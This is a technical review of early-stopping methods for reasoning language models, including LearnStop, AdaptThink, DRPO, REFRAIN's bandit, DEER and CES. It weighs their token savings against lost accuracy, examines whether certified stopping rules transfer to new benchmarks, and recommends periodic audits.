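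Checking after every few tokens is impractical, so they then teach the model to propose its own stopping points. They insert a special stop token into training traces after sentences where a forced answer already matches the final one, and fine-tune the model on these traces. Reinforcement learning then rewards early proposals that lead to a correct answer. When the system runs, a proposal ends the trace only if the classifier agrees, so the model decides when to check instead of the operator. On two medical and two mathematics sets, the average trace fell from 4,799 tokens to 1,290, and accuracy fell from 74.9% to 74.2%.

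AdaptThink (2025) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model the coarser choice of whether to reason at all. The model answers easy questions directly and writes a full trace for hard ones. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, AdaptThink shortened traces by a factor of 2.2 and ESTAR by a factor of 3.7. Users of Alibaba's Qwen3 models make this kind of choice themselves, by switching reasoning off or, as Dong and colleagues note, by setting a thinking budget.

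Dong and colleagues also compared AdaptThink with early exits certified at the 5% limit, both starting from the same 7B distillation of DeepSeek-R1. For the certified exit, they chose either a token limit or LearnStop, whichever used fewer tokens on the calibration questions. They counted all generated tokens, including the response, and graded the unchanged model on its usual response.

| Benchmark | Unchanged model | AdaptThink | Questions AdaptThink loses | Certified exit |
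|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89.0% | 90.4%, saves 36% | 4.5% | 86.3%, saves 19% |
| MATH-500 | 89.0% | 89.9%, saves 56% | 3.4% | 86.6%, saves 24% |
| MMLU-Pro | 57.7% | 56.7%, saves 20% | 9.5% | 56.0%, saves 28% |

On mathematics AdaptThink is clearly better, saving about twice as much with no loss of accuracy. On MMLU-Pro the certified exit saves more, and on nearly a tenth of all questions AdaptThink is wrong where the unchanged model is right. The reverse happens on 8.5% of questions, so AdaptThink's accuracy falls by only one point. Much of this exchange may be chance, since the two models sample their traces separately and a second run of the unchanged model would also miss some questions that the first got right.

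AdaptThink has no bound on lost answers, but an operator could test it like any other candidate. It would probably fail at the 5% limit. On 660 calibration questions from GSM8K, the test allows 23 losses, and AdaptThink's 4.5% loss rate would give about 30. On 250 from MATH-500, the test allows six, and AdaptThink's 3.4% loss rate would give eight or nine. At a 10% limit, it would very likely pass on both.

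Retraining saves so much because it can change how the model reasons. A stopping rule removes the end of a trace, while training can also make every paragraph before it shorter. DRPO, the training behind DRPO-7B, handles length differently for correct and incorrect responses, so that it doesn't punish a long trace that was needed. Ehab and colleagues' measurements include the model before and after this training, with usual responses:

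| Benchmark | Before DRPO | After DRPO | After DRPO, with OS-Pruner at price zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.6%, 1,443 | 91.5%, 430 | 91.3%, 361 |
| MATH-500 | 91.8%, 3,759 | 93.2%, 1,245 | 92.8%, 1,050 |
| AIME | 46.4%, 10,240 | 44.3%, 4,624 | 43.6%, 4,127 |

DRPO removed 55% to 70% of the tokens, far more than any stopping policy removed from the original model's output at similar accuracy. OS-Pruner then removed another 11% to 16% while lowering accuracy by less than one point. The two methods can be combined, but a stopping rule can save little once the model has learned to reason briefly.

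Retraining the model has drawbacks that a separate stopping rule avoids. The operator needs the weights and the means to train them. Ehab and colleagues also warn that such training can worsen the model's performance on questions unlike those it trained on, such as commonsense ones. A separate stopping policy can also stop the model at the wrong point on unfamiliar questions, but the operator can switch it off and restore the original model.

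## Does the bandit find a better threshold?

Unlike learned stopping policies, REFRAIN needs no recorded traces or graded answers, because its bandit tunes the threshold while the service runs. REFRAIN cut Qwen3-8B's token use by roughly a quarter to a half, but this doesn't show that the bandit helps, because the discriminator would save tokens at any fixed threshold too.

A direct test would compare the bandit with the best of the five thresholds when each is held fixed. Sun and colleagues don't report this comparison. They compare the bandit with thresholds picked at random and with a simpler bandit, running each once with one random seed.

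### Random thresholds and a simpler bandit

On MATH-500 with Qwen3-8B, picking one of the five thresholds at random for each problem gave 442 correct answers out of 500 (88.4%) and used 1.68 million tokens. The bandit gave 456 correct answers (91.2%) and used 1.61 million tokens.

The simpler bandit, ε-greedy, usually picks the threshold with the best average reward so far, but with a small probability ε it picks one of the five thresholds at random.

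| Benchmark | Questions | ε-greedy | REFRAIN's bandit | Extra correct answers with REFRAIN's bandit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 94.6%, 1.70M tokens | 94.5%, 1.68M tokens | −1 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 91.2%, 1.72M | 91.2%, 1.61M | 0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 82.5%, 0.79M | 84.0%, 0.76M | 19 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 55.1%, 1.39M | 60.1%, 1.42M | 10 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that their bandit is more robust when the questions vary a lot in content, as on the last two benchmarks. The GPQA-Diamond result is weak evidence for this. Both runs answered the same 198 questions, so only the ones they disagreed on matter. If they disagreed on 40, chance alone would produce a net difference of ten or more about 15% of the time. When Sun and colleagues reworded the prompt, full reasoning's score on the same benchmark changed by 15 questions, and REFRAIN's 6.6-point gain over full reasoning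 fell to 0.0 and −0.5 points.

The random-threshold result is harder to dismiss. With 40 disagreements, a net difference of 14 or more would arise by chance only about 4% of the time. Sun and colleagues also ran 22 versions of REFRAIN with a bandit on MATH-500, with changes to the phrase list, encoder, reward, settings and prompt. All of them beat the random run, though the worst did so by only three questions.

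The token counts don't support the bandit in the same way. The main run used 1.61 million tokens, the fewest of all 22 runs. The seven runs that only changed a setting used 1.67 to 1.72 million, and random selection falls within that range. A typical saving on MATH-500 is therefore about 36%, not the reported 39%, and choosing thresholds at random saves about as much.

### How little the bandit learns from 198 questions

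Sun and colleagues don't report how often the bandit picked each threshold, but their published settings are enough to estimate it. Those settings are five thresholds, an exploration constant of 1, and a store of the last 100 rewards for each threshold. All the figures in this subsection are calculated from these settings and ignore random variation in the rewards.

By the end of GPQA-Diamond, a threshold that the bandit has tried 40 times gets an exploration bonus of

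$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 198}{40}}\approx 0.51$$

This bonus is large compared with any likely difference between the thresholds. Suppose one threshold earns 0.05 more than each of the others. The bandit keeps the average reward plus the bonus roughly equal across the thresholds, so the best threshold's bonus must be 0.05 smaller. This happens when the best threshold has had about 46 tries and the others 38 each, which gives bonuses of 0.48 and 0.53. Random choice would give each threshold about 40 tries.

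If the best threshold were also five points more accurate than the others, always using it would gain about eight correct answers over random choice on GPQA-Diamond, while the bandit would gain 0.3. So the bandit can't have gained its ten-question lead over ε-greedy by finding a better threshold.

The bandit does better with longer streams. The table gives the share of questions that go to the best threshold by the end of a stream, for three sizes of that threshold's lead in average reward. Random choice would give 20% in every case.

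| Questions in the stream | Lead of 0.05 | Lead of 0.10 | Lead of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 198 (GPQA-Diamond) | 23% | 27% | 37% |
| 500 (MATH-500) | 39% | 51% | 67% |
| 1,319 (GSM8K) | 77% | 82% | 88% |

On GSM8K the bandit has enough questions to settle on a threshold, but REFRAIN, ε-greedy and full reasoning score within half a point of each other.

The same arithmetic casts doubt on the 14-question gap on MATH-500. Full reasoning got 457 problems right. If no threshold is more accurate than full reasoning, random choice lost about 15 problems to bad thresholds, using each about 100 times, while the bandit lost one. The bandit must then have used the bad thresholds about a fifteenth as often, or seven times each. With a bonus this large, it would use a threshold that rarely only if the threshold's average reward were about 1.0 below the highest. The likelihood score itself only runs from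 0 to 1, so a difference that large is practically impossible.

The best threshold might be better than full reasoning. If it solved ten more problems, the bandit would have to use the bad thresholds about 44 times each, and the reward gap would be 0.18, still nearly as large as the whole length penalty on an average output. Random selection may really have done worse, but the bandit's preference for good thresholds probably explains only a small part of the gap. The rest may be bad luck in one run or an unreported difference between the two programs.

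Theory gives no firmer assurance at this scale. Bajpai and Hanawal prove that, with high probability, a UCB bandit tries a worse arm no more than about

$$\frac{8\ln T}{\Delta^2}$$

times in $T$ questions, where $\Delta$ is the arm's shortfall in average reward. For a shortfall of 0.05 and four worse arms, the limits add up to more than the whole stream until $T$ reaches about 150,000. At 0.20 the figure is about 7,000. These are worst-case limits and real bandits learn faster, but even the fastest rule that Papanikolaou and colleagues tested on image networks needed 4,000 to 6,000 decisions to settle.

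### What the sensitivity tests suggest

Sun and colleagues varied four of the bandit's settings on MATH-500 and found that accuracy and token use changed little. They take this as a sign of robustness, but it could also mean that the choice of threshold hardly matters.

| Change | Accuracy | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 91.2% | 1.61 |
| Nine thresholds from 0.50 to 0.90 | 90.6% | 1.69 |
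| Last 50 rewards per threshold | 91.8% | 1.68 |
| Last 3 rewards per threshold | 90.2% | 1.72 |
| Length weight 0.3 | 91.8% | 1.71 |
| Length weight 100 | 89.0% | 1.69 |
| First-question penalty ten times larger | 91.6% | 1.70 |
| First-question penalty ten times smaller | 91.2% | 1.67 |

The most informative test raised the weight on length in the reward from 0.2 to 100. At that weight, an average output gets a reward of about −99, and the likelihood of the answer makes almost no difference. A bandit rewarded almost entirely for short outputs should move to whichever threshold stops soonest, and token use should fall. Instead, token use rose by 5%, and 11 fewer answers were right. Sun and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to the bandit's tendency to stop earlier, which doesn't fit the rise in token use.

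Either output length barely depends on the threshold between 0.60 and 0.80, or the bandit failed to find the threshold with the shortest outputs. The second explanation is plausible because the first question is penalized only 0.0001 per token, so the threshold used for it gets a reward of about 0.6, while the other four start near −100. The exploration bonus never exceeds about 3.5, which is too small to close that gap, so the bandit may have stayed with its first threshold for a long time by accident. Either way, the bandit didn't control the number of tokens.

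The first-question penalty has a similar side effect. When the penalty is ten times larger, an output of average length (about 3,200 tokens) would give the first threshold a reward of about −2.3. The published settings imply that the bandit would then avoid that threshold for about 300 of the 500 problems. Accuracy with the larger penalty was 0.4 points higher than in the main run. If avoiding one threshold for more than half the problems makes no visible difference to accuracy, a bandit probably can't gain much by choosing among the thresholds.

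When the bandit keeps only three rewards per threshold, the exploration bonus can become equal for all five thresholds after as few as 15 questions. From then on, the bandit picks the threshold with the best average over three answers, and that average is mostly noise. Sun and colleagues rightly call this setting unreasonable, but it lost only five questions.

The paper describes the bandit's choices only for the test with nine thresholds, where it reports that the bandit still mostly chose thresholds between 0.60 and 0.80. Five of the nine lie in that range, so a random choice would land there 56% of the time. Without the counts, nobody can tell whether the bandit chose that range more often than chance.

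They didn't vary the exploration constant, which has the most direct effect on how fast the bandit settles. They chose 1 because it is common practice.

### A reward for confident errors

The bandit can also settle on the wrong threshold, since its reward measures confidence and not correctness. Suppose the running mean is 3,200 tokens when the program reaches a MATH-500 problem. If the program stops at 1,600 tokens and the model gives a wrong answer with a likelihood of 0.97, the reward is 0.97 − 0.10 = 0.87. If the program lets the model continue to 4,000 tokens and it gives the right answer with a likelihood of 0.99, the reward is 0.99 − 0.25 = 0.74. Because the wrong answer earns the higher reward, the bandit learns to prefer the threshold that produced it.

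Individual mistakes of this kind would do no harm if the average reward still ranked the thresholds correctly, but that requires confidence to fall when a threshold starts to produce more errors. If the errors are as confident as the correct answers, the thresholds' average rewards differ only because of length, and the bandit comes to favour the threshold that stops soonest. Althoubi found that a reasoning model's more confident answers can be the less accurate ones, which suggests that this is a risk.

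Bajpai and Hanawal measured the effect in early-exit networks. They ran UAT's bandit with and without the reliability estimate that its reward multiplies by confidence, and kept the penalty for depth in both cases. The table gives the task score and the speed relative to the full network.

| Reward | Dialogue summaries (ROUGE-L) | Image captions (BLEU-4) | Question answering (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
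| Full network, no early exit | 48.8, 1.00× | 44.0, 1.00× | 83.0, 1.00× |
| Confidence minus depth penalty | 44.8, 1.70× | 39.2, 1.79× | 80.6, 1.62× |
| Confidence × reliability minus depth penalty | 48.1, 1.98× | 43.3, 1.79× | 83.2, 1.82× |

With plain confidence as the reward, the closest equivalent to REFRAIN's, the network lost 2.4 to 4.8 points. With the reliability factor included, it lost less than one point and was as fast or faster. Part of the difference may come from the exit decisions rather than the bandit, because UAT also uses the product of confidence and reliability to decide whether an input exits. Still, the result is a reason not to treat confidence as a stand-in for correctness.

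Bajpai and Hanawal also give examples of the errors the factor is meant to catch. For the phrase "a movie with two stars", which the dataset labels as positive, the model's confidence in the wrong label averaged 82%. They suggest that the model treats numbers in phrases like this as ratings.

Sun and colleagues found that separate reward models didn't clearly improve on the likelihood, but this doesn't settle whether a better reward would help. On GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions, the bandit spreads its choices almost evenly whatever the reward is, so changing the reward can do little to help or hurt. REFRAIN got nine fewer questions right there with the reward model than with the likelihood. That difference is probably chance variation between runs, and it is almost exactly the size of REFRAIN's lead over ε-greedy.

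### One threshold for a whole stream

REFRAIN's bandit doesn't use the question to pick the threshold, so at any moment an easy sum and a graduate physics problem would get the same threshold. Traces still differ in length because the discriminator's output depends on the text.

The loss from using one threshold for every question depends on how much the best threshold varies between questions. Suppose half the questions are easy and earn a reward of 0.85 at a threshold of 0.60 and 0.75 at 0.80. The other half are hard and earn 0.55 at 0.60 and 0.75 at 0.80. The bandit should settle on 0.80, which averages 0.75, while choosing by difficulty would average 0.80. More learning won't close that 0.05 gap unless the bandit can tell the two kinds of question apart.

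A bandit can in principle follow a gradual change in the mix of questions, and Sun and colleagues chose their algorithm for that reason. They report results for each benchmark separately and none for a mixed stream, so they didn't test this ability.

REFRAIN's length penalty may mislead the bandit after such a change. Suppose the service has answered 1,221 CommonsenseQA questions, with outputs averaging 620 tokens, and then receives GPQA-Diamond questions, with outputs averaging 7,200. If the running mean covers all earlier outputs, the first of these would receive a penalty of 2.3 and a reward of about −1.4. Each such reward lowers an average over 100 rewards by about 0.02. A threshold leading by 0.05 would lose its lead after three hard questions, and the bandit would switch to another threshold, whose average would fall in the same way. After 100 hard questions, the penalty would still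 be about 1.3. These rewards reflect the length of the new outputs and contain almost no information about the thresholds.

The separate stores cause a problem later. By the calculation used for the table of shares, if one threshold leads by 0.05, REFRAIN's bandit stops trying the other four after about 400 questions. It stops because the leader's store is full, so its bonus no longer shrinks.

Garivier and Moulines avoid this with a window that all the arms share. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) gives the bonus for arm $i$ at round $t$ as

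$$B\sqrt{\frac{\xi\log(\min(t,\tau))}{N_t(\tau,i)}}$$

Here $\tau$ is the window length in rounds, $N_t(\tau,i)$ is the number of times the bandit played arm $i$ within the window, and $B$ and $\xi$ are constants. According to the survey, the method had far lower regret than unmodified UCB-1 on problems whose rewards change.

But it wouldn't work with REFRAIN's other settings. With a shared window of 500 questions and the same bonus, a threshold that led by 0.05 would receive only 25% of the questions, however long the service ran, because old evidence would drop out of the window about as fast as the bandit collected new evidence. A service would need a much longer window, a smaller bonus, or both.

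### Getting more out of each question

A service gives the bandit more questions to learn from than a benchmark does. If the questions stay the same in kind, the bandit would choose a threshold with a lead of 0.05 for 97% of a stream of 10,000. However, Sun and colleagues tested no stream longer than 1,319 questions.

Lowering the exploration constant from 1 to 0.2 shrinks the bonus, so the bandit would use the best threshold on 42% of GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions instead of 23%. But it would then be choosing between averages of about 30 rewards each. If single rewards have a standard deviation of about 0.2, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 0.05, as large as the best threshold's lead, so the bandit would often settle on the wrong threshold.

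A better remedy is to run a question at 0.80 and take trial answers along the way. A lower threshold never stops a trace later than a higher one, so this run passes every point at which 0.60, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.75 would have stopped. Taking a trial answer at each of these points shows how all five thresholds would have done on that question, whereas the bandit gets a result for only one.

Comparing the thresholds on the same traces also removes most of the noise. Suppose an operator has 1,000 questions with known answers and accuracy is about 90%. If each of the five thresholds is tested on a separate 200 questions, the difference in accuracy between two of them has a standard error of 3 points. If the program tests all five on every trace, and two thresholds lead to different results on 5% of the questions, the standard error is about 0.7 points. The operator can also measure success by the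 known answers instead of the likelihood. An operator who already checks a sample of answers, as Dong and colleagues recommend, could collect this evidence at little extra expense and wouldn't need a bandit to choose among five thresholds.

*Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* illustrates the advantage of recorded data. Its optimised threshold came from a statistical model fitted to 50 recorded programming tasks with ten revisions each, and took seconds to find on a laptop-class chip. That threshold beat the UCB bandit in every comparison on 50 new tasks. The bandit had eleven thresholds to try, so it could use each only four or five times. Its score also included the tasks it learned on, whereas the optimised threshold was set before the first task.

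### The ceiling, and choosing by question

Even a perfect bandit can only match the best fixed threshold among its arms. Bajpai and Hanawal ran UAT on a sentence-pair benchmark in five random orders, and it had lower regret than random thresholds, a fixed threshold or always using the last layer. Their regret plot is easy to misread because the fixed threshold was a conventional one, not the best. Regret is measured against the best arm, which therefore has zero regret by definition.

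Sometimes the best fixed threshold is the best rule of any kind. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* proves this, under two conditions, for a loop that revises code and keeps the best version so far. A better program must lead, on average, to at least as good a next version, and the expected improvement must shrink as the program gets better. The best policy is then to stop once the score reaches a certain level, which is the same at every revision.

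A reasoning trace doesn't meet these conditions. REFRAIN's signal is the similarity of two paragraphs, which doesn't measure answer quality, and a model can abandon a right answer for a wrong one. Ehab and colleagues argue for replacing the fixed threshold with a policy that lets the model continue only when the expected improvement in its answer is worth more than the extra tokens.

A contextual bandit can do better than the best fixed threshold because it chooses using features of each question. For each arm, it learns how the reward depends on those features, then picks the arm with the highest predicted reward plus an exploration bonus. *Evolving Memory, Learning to Meta-Control* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a contextual bandit for a different decision. Its system, OMCE, chooses whether a language-model agent should solve a task directly, look at past cases, use general guidance,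 or first distil new guidance from past cases. The features are nine numbers, including the relevance and reliability of the retrieved memories.

For each action $a$ the bandit keeps a matrix $A_a$ and a vector $b_a$, and predicts the reward for features $x$ as $x^\top A_a^{-1}b_a$. After each task, with reward $r$, it updates them:

$$A_a\leftarrow\gamma A_a+\mathbf 1[a\text{ chosen}]\,x x^\top,\qquad b_a\leftarrow\gamma b_a+\mathbf 1[a\text{ chosen}]\,r\,x$$

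If the only feature were the constant 1, $A_a$ would be the number of times the bandit had tried action $a$, $b_a$ the sum of the rewards, and the prediction their average, as in an ordinary bandit. The forgetting factor $\gamma$, at most 1, shrinks old evidence for every action, including those the bandit has stopped choosing. With $\gamma=0.99$, if the bandit has tried an action 40 times and then doesn't choose it for 100 tasks, those tries count as about 15. The bonus for that action grows as the count shrinks, so the bandit eventually tries it again, which REFRAIN's separate stores don't ensure.

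Zhao and colleagues tested OMCE with four language models on conversation, reasoning and two coding benchmarks. Its first-attempt success was up to 20.5 points higher than the strongest rival's. On one of the coding benchmarks, BigCodeBench, a method that reuses experience by a fixed routine beat it with three of the four models. First-attempt success fell when the researchers froze the controller, so continued learning contributed to the result.

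For early stopping, the arms would be thresholds, and the features might be the question's length, its subject, or the model's confidence before it starts to reason. But a bandit with nine features and five thresholds has to learn 45 numbers instead of five averages, and REFRAIN's bandit already has too few questions to estimate the five. OMCE also learns from real feedback on each task, such as whether the code passes its tests, whereas a contextual bandit rewarded by the likelihood would learn which kinds of question the model is most confident about after a short trace. Those may include questions it gets wrong.

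## Do stopping rules hold when the questions change?

The kinds of questions a service receives may change, and its operator may replace the model. Sun and colleagues designed REFRAIN's bandit to adapt to such changes but tested it on one benchmark at a time. Dong and colleagues measured how rules with a fixed setting perform when the questions change.

### Moving a certified rule to another benchmark

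The LearnStop paper certified two kinds of stopping rule at a 5% limit on lost-correct risk. One was a static budget, a single token limit for every question, and the other was LearnStop, a classifier on trial answers, with its threshold. The paper then applied each rule unchanged to a different benchmark with the same model. Four models and up to five benchmarks gave 44 ordered pairs of benchmarks.

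On the benchmark used for calibration, the average risk never exceeded 3.6%. On another benchmark, the static budget and LearnStop each broke the 5% limit in 18 of the 44 pairs. The worst cases, 50.8% for the static budget and 45.0% for LearnStop, came from calibrating on GSM8K and testing on MATH-500 with the 7B distillation of DeepSeek-R1. With full reasoning, that model gets 88% of MATH-500 right, so the static budget lost more than half of the model's correct answers.

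The table gives the risk in percent for Qwen3-8B, with the static budget first and LearnStop second. The benchmarks are ordered by average trace length, from 1,459 tokens on GSM8K to 6,809 on GPQA-Diamond. AQuA contains multiple-choice math word problems.

| Calibrated on | Used on GSM8K | Used on AQuA | Used on MMLU-Pro | Used on MATH-500 | Used on GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.2 / 3.6 | 7.9 / 17.8 | 13.0 / 15.2 | 22.6 / 21.6 | 26.3 / 27.4 |
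| AQuA | 0.4 / 1.1 | 2.1 / 2.5 | 2.8 / 3.4 | 5.5 / 9.3 | 9.3 / 6.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.5 / 1.5 | 2.8 / 1.6 | 3.1 / 3.1 | 6.0 / 8.2 | 9.8 / 5.3 |
| MATH-500 | 0.0 / 0.3 | 0.1 / 0.7 | 1.2 / 1.7 | 2.5 / 2.9 | 4.0 / 4.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.0 / 1.6 | 0.0 / 1.8 | 0.2 / 1.8 | 0.6 / 5.8 | 1.8 / 1.1 |

Nearly all the failures come from moving a rule to longer traces. Across the four models, 22 pairs go in that direction. The static budget broke the limit in 17 and LearnStop in 16. Two of LearnStop's six successes count only because the rule calibrated on GSM8K for the distilled Llama model never stopped a trace early.

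A static token budget that leaves room for nearly all arithmetic problems cuts off the model's reasoning on many competition problems. The budget set on GSM8K removed 71% of Qwen3-8B's tokens on MATH-500.

LearnStop may adapt poorly to new questions even though it looks at each trace, because two of its eight inputs are the number of tokens written so far and the number of checkpoints passed. On GSM8K the classifier learns that an answer given after 1,500 tokens is almost always safe, and it probably applies that rule to problems where it is false. It did much worse than the static budget on AQuA, perhaps because AQuA's answers are single letters, which repeat more easily than numbers and so look settled sooner.

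In the other direction, the rules rarely break the limit but save fewer tokens than they could. The static budget broke the limit in one of 22 pairs and LearnStop in two. On average, the static budget saved 6.7% of the tokens and LearnStop 14.8%, compared with 24.3% and 28.0% if they had been calibrated on the new benchmark.

Dong and colleagues note that a switch between benchmarks is a larger change than most services see, but a partial change can still raise the risk too far. If one in ten questions to a service calibrated on GSM8K came from MATH-500, the static budget's risk would rise from 3.2% to 0.9 × 3.2% + 0.1 × 22.6%, or 5.1%.

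### What recalibration restores

Repeating the certification on questions from the new benchmark brought the average risk back under 5% in all 44 pairs. The static budget then saved 20.7% of the tokens on average, as much as if the operator had calibrated it on that benchmark from the start.

LearnStop has two parts that can be updated for new questions, a classifier and a threshold. Updating only the threshold saved 19.1%, and retraining the classifier as well raised the saving to 24.4%. The old classifier therefore remains mostly useful, but the old threshold makes the rule unsafe. In another test, Dong and colleagues trained the classifier only on other benchmarks and set the threshold on the target benchmark. In 7 of 15 model-benchmark combinations, the saving was within three points of that from a classifier trained on the target.

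Recalibration saves more when the operator has well over the minimum of 59 questions. On the 37 pairs with enough data to compare sizes, the static budget saved 13.9% when recalibrated on 100 questions, 19.1% on 200, and 23.8% on half of the benchmark.

### DEER on a different model

Each of those pairs kept the model fixed. The published results for DEER, which stops when the model is confident in a trial answer, suggest that changing the model can be just as disruptive as changing the questions. In the first version of their paper, Yang and colleagues found shorter traces and higher accuracy on four DeepSeek distillations. The version presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations extended these gains to 11 models and 10 benchmarks, with traces 19% to 80% shorter and accuracy 0.3 to 5.0 points higher.

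Sun and colleagues reimplemented DEER to compare it with REFRAIN. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B scored 67.25% with DEER, 94.24% with full reasoning and 92.49% with no reasoning trace. Either the threshold was wrong for this model or the reimplementation was faulty.

The low score seems to come from stopping partway through the reasoning. DEER used about 480 tokens per question, against 2,000 for full reasoning. When Sun and colleagues cut every trace after 512 thinking tokens, the model did nearly as badly, at 76.12%. Both scores are below the score without a trace, probably because a model that skips its trace still works the problem out in its response, while a model that is cut off has to answer from unfinished reasoning.

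DEER would stop this early if Qwen3-8B became confident too soon, and evidence suggests that it does. *When Is Thinking Enough* (2026) reports that DEER's designers found the Qwen3 models overconfident and added a second condition: after giving a trial answer, the model must also generate the end-of-thinking marker by itself. With the confidence test alone, DEER had the lowest accuracy of the variants compared on MATH-500, and a rule that used only the marker did better.

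The first version of the DEER paper, from April 2025, describes only the confidence test. Sun and colleagues cite the 2025 preprint and write that they reproduced the method as described, but they do not give their threshold. I think they ran the confidence test alone, which would match the first version of the paper but not the method Yang and colleagues used on Qwen3.

 

The threshold matters too. When Yang and colleagues varied it for the 7B distillation on MATH-500, values from 0.94 to 0.97 gave similar results, but at 0.9 accuracy dropped sharply for little extra saving. *LYNX* (2025), which proposes a rival method, notes that DEER's threshold needs tuning by hand for each model and sampling temperature. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is. Yang and colleagues always took the most likely token, while Sun and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which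 sharpens the probabilities. For example, it turns probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 into 0.975 and 0.025. A program that read the sharpened values would pass a threshold of 0.95 too easily, though nothing shows that Sun and colleagues' program read them.

A general programming error is less likely, because the same reimplementation worked on gpt-oss-20b, where DEER beat full reasoning on GSM8K by two points. However, DEER's below-chance score on GPQA-Diamond suggests some trouble with reading the answers.

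Other teams got much better results from DEER on Qwen3. In the comparison by Hosseini and colleagues, it lost less than four points on each of two Qwen3 models. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) tuned DEER's threshold on development questions in 18 test environments. One setting saved 28.2% of the tokens and lost 0.33 points of accuracy, and a stricter one saved 20.8% with no loss. These figures are slightly optimistic because they come from the same questions used for tuning. Still, the 67% score is only weak evidence against DEER with a suitable setting, though it is good evidence that a confidence rule should be rechecked before it is used on a new model.

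A stopping rule can also fail on a new model because the model doesn't stop when the rule triggers. QwQ-32B, for example, keeps reasoning after the marker inserted to end its reasoning. Yang and colleagues found that DEER shortened QwQ-32B's output by 24% but made three more errors than full reasoning.

### Evidence that accumulates along one trace

CES, Lee and colleagues' method that compares a signal with its own recent trend, has no threshold on the signal to carry over to new questions. It uses an e-process, a running measure of the evidence against a hypothesis that starts at 1 and never becomes negative. If the hypothesis is true, the expected value of the e-process is at most 1 whenever someone chooses to stop. An ordinary significance test lacks this property because it assumes a sample size fixed in advance, so repeating one after every paragraph would produce false alarms far more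 often than the stated rate.

In CES the hypothesis is that the signal has no tendency to sit above its trend. The signal $s_t$ is the number of identical trial answers in a row, capped at eight, divided by eight and smoothed. The trend $e_t$ is a slower average that moves 5% of the way towards the signal at each paragraph. The program bets on the gap $\phi_t=s_t-e_t$, and the stake depends on how earlier bets turned out:

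$$\lambda_t=\frac{\sum_{i<t}\phi_i}{1+\sum_{i<t}\phi_i^2},\qquad\text{kept between } 0 \text{ and } \tfrac12$$

After each paragraph, it multiplies its money by $1+\lambda_t\phi_t$. The table below shows this calculation for a trace whose trial answer never changes, with the trend starting at the signal's first value.

| Identical answers in a row | Signal | Trend | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 1.0 |
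| 5 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.28 | 3.2 |
| 15 | 0.98 | 0.43 | 11.5 |
| 18 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 22.4 |
| 27 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 107 |

The program stops when the money reaches $1/\alpha$. If the answer never changes, that happens at the 15th identical answer for $\alpha=0.1$, the 18th for 0.05 and the 27th for 0.01, so CES is the same as answer convergence with a long required run. Earlier changes of answer would shift these counts.

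The limit of $\alpha$ on false alarms holds for any model and any kind of question, but only if the hypothesis is true. The hypothesis is false whenever the answer settles, which is when the rule is supposed to act. For signals that do drift upwards, Lee and colleagues prove a looser bound, $\alpha c$, where $c$ is at least the expected amount of money at the end of the trace. They estimate $c$ at 158 to 1,118, so at $\alpha=0.01$ the bound is above 1 and rules nothing out. For a 5% bound, the money would have to reach roughly 3,000 to 22,000.

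Lee and colleagues also measured the lost-correct risk of CES, which averaged 26% at $\alpha=0.1$ and 13% at $\alpha=0.01$. Even at 0.01, the risk was above 5% for all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. With the same $\alpha$, Qwen3-8B lost 6.8% of the questions on MATH-500 and 16.5% on AIME. The same setting can be used on other questions without changing the program, but the error rate still depends on the questions. Lee and colleagues recommend adding a calibration step where a strict error limit matters.

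Their transfer test uses each of the 12 combinations as a source for the other 11, which makes 132 pairs. It compares CES with the procedure from *Conformal Thinking*, using thresholds set on 50 source questions and then applied to the target. Averaged over the pairs, CES was more accurate at the same token use over the whole range tested, and the transferred thresholds did much worse than thresholds set on the target itself. Lee and colleagues show this only as curves, so the size of the gap is hard to state. With Qwen3-8B on AIME as the source, strict limits often left no usable threshold, and looser ones gave thresholds that were too cautious for other combinations. This excess caution fits the pattern in the 44 pairs, since AIME problems need long traces.

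The comparison favors CES in one respect, because 50 questions are too few for the rival's loose test at any strict limit. All 132 pairs also involve mathematics. On GPQA-Diamond, run separately with five models, CES again beat the calibrated rules, but the best signal changed. Answer stability was best up to 60% of full token use and entropy after the end-of-thinking marker was best at 80%, so an operator without labels would not know which to choose.

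CES also adds 45% to 85% to the tokens of a full trace, depending on the model and benchmark, because it generates a trial answer after every paragraph. If that overhead grows evenly along the trace, CES saves tokens only when it stops before the 69% mark at the lowest overhead, or before the 54% mark at the highest.

### Auditing a deployed rule

CES and REFRAIN's bandit both adjust without labels, and neither can detect when it has stopped the model before a correct answer, because the model never wrote that answer. Grading the answers the model did give doesn't reveal this either. If the share of wrong answers rises from 8% to 15%, the new questions may be harder, or the rule may be stopping too soon.

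The figures a service records can be misleading. Over the 44 pairs, the transferred static budgets saved 31.1% of the tokens and lost 8.6% of the questions, while the recalibrated ones saved 20.7% and lost 2.6%. An operator who tracked only token use would mistake the change of questions for an improvement. The bandit also receives the model's confidence, but Qwen3-8B's results with DEER suggest that confidence can stay high when the model stops too early.

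Dong and colleagues recommend a periodic audit. The operator takes a sample of current traffic, finds the correct answers, and runs each question twice, once with the stopping rule and once to the end. The share of questions answered correctly only with full reasoning estimates the lost-correct risk. If this estimate exceeds the target, or if the operator knows the mix of questions has changed, the operator recalibrates. The sample has to come from current traffic because the old calibration questions would give the risk for the old mix.

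A small audit can detect large failures. If the operator audits 100 questions and raises an alarm at ten or more losses, a true risk of exactly 5% gives a false alarm less than 3% of the time. The same rule would almost always detect the move from GSM8K to MATH-500, where the risk is above 20%. It would detect a rise to 8% only about 28% of the time, so detecting small drifts requires larger samples or several audits taken together.

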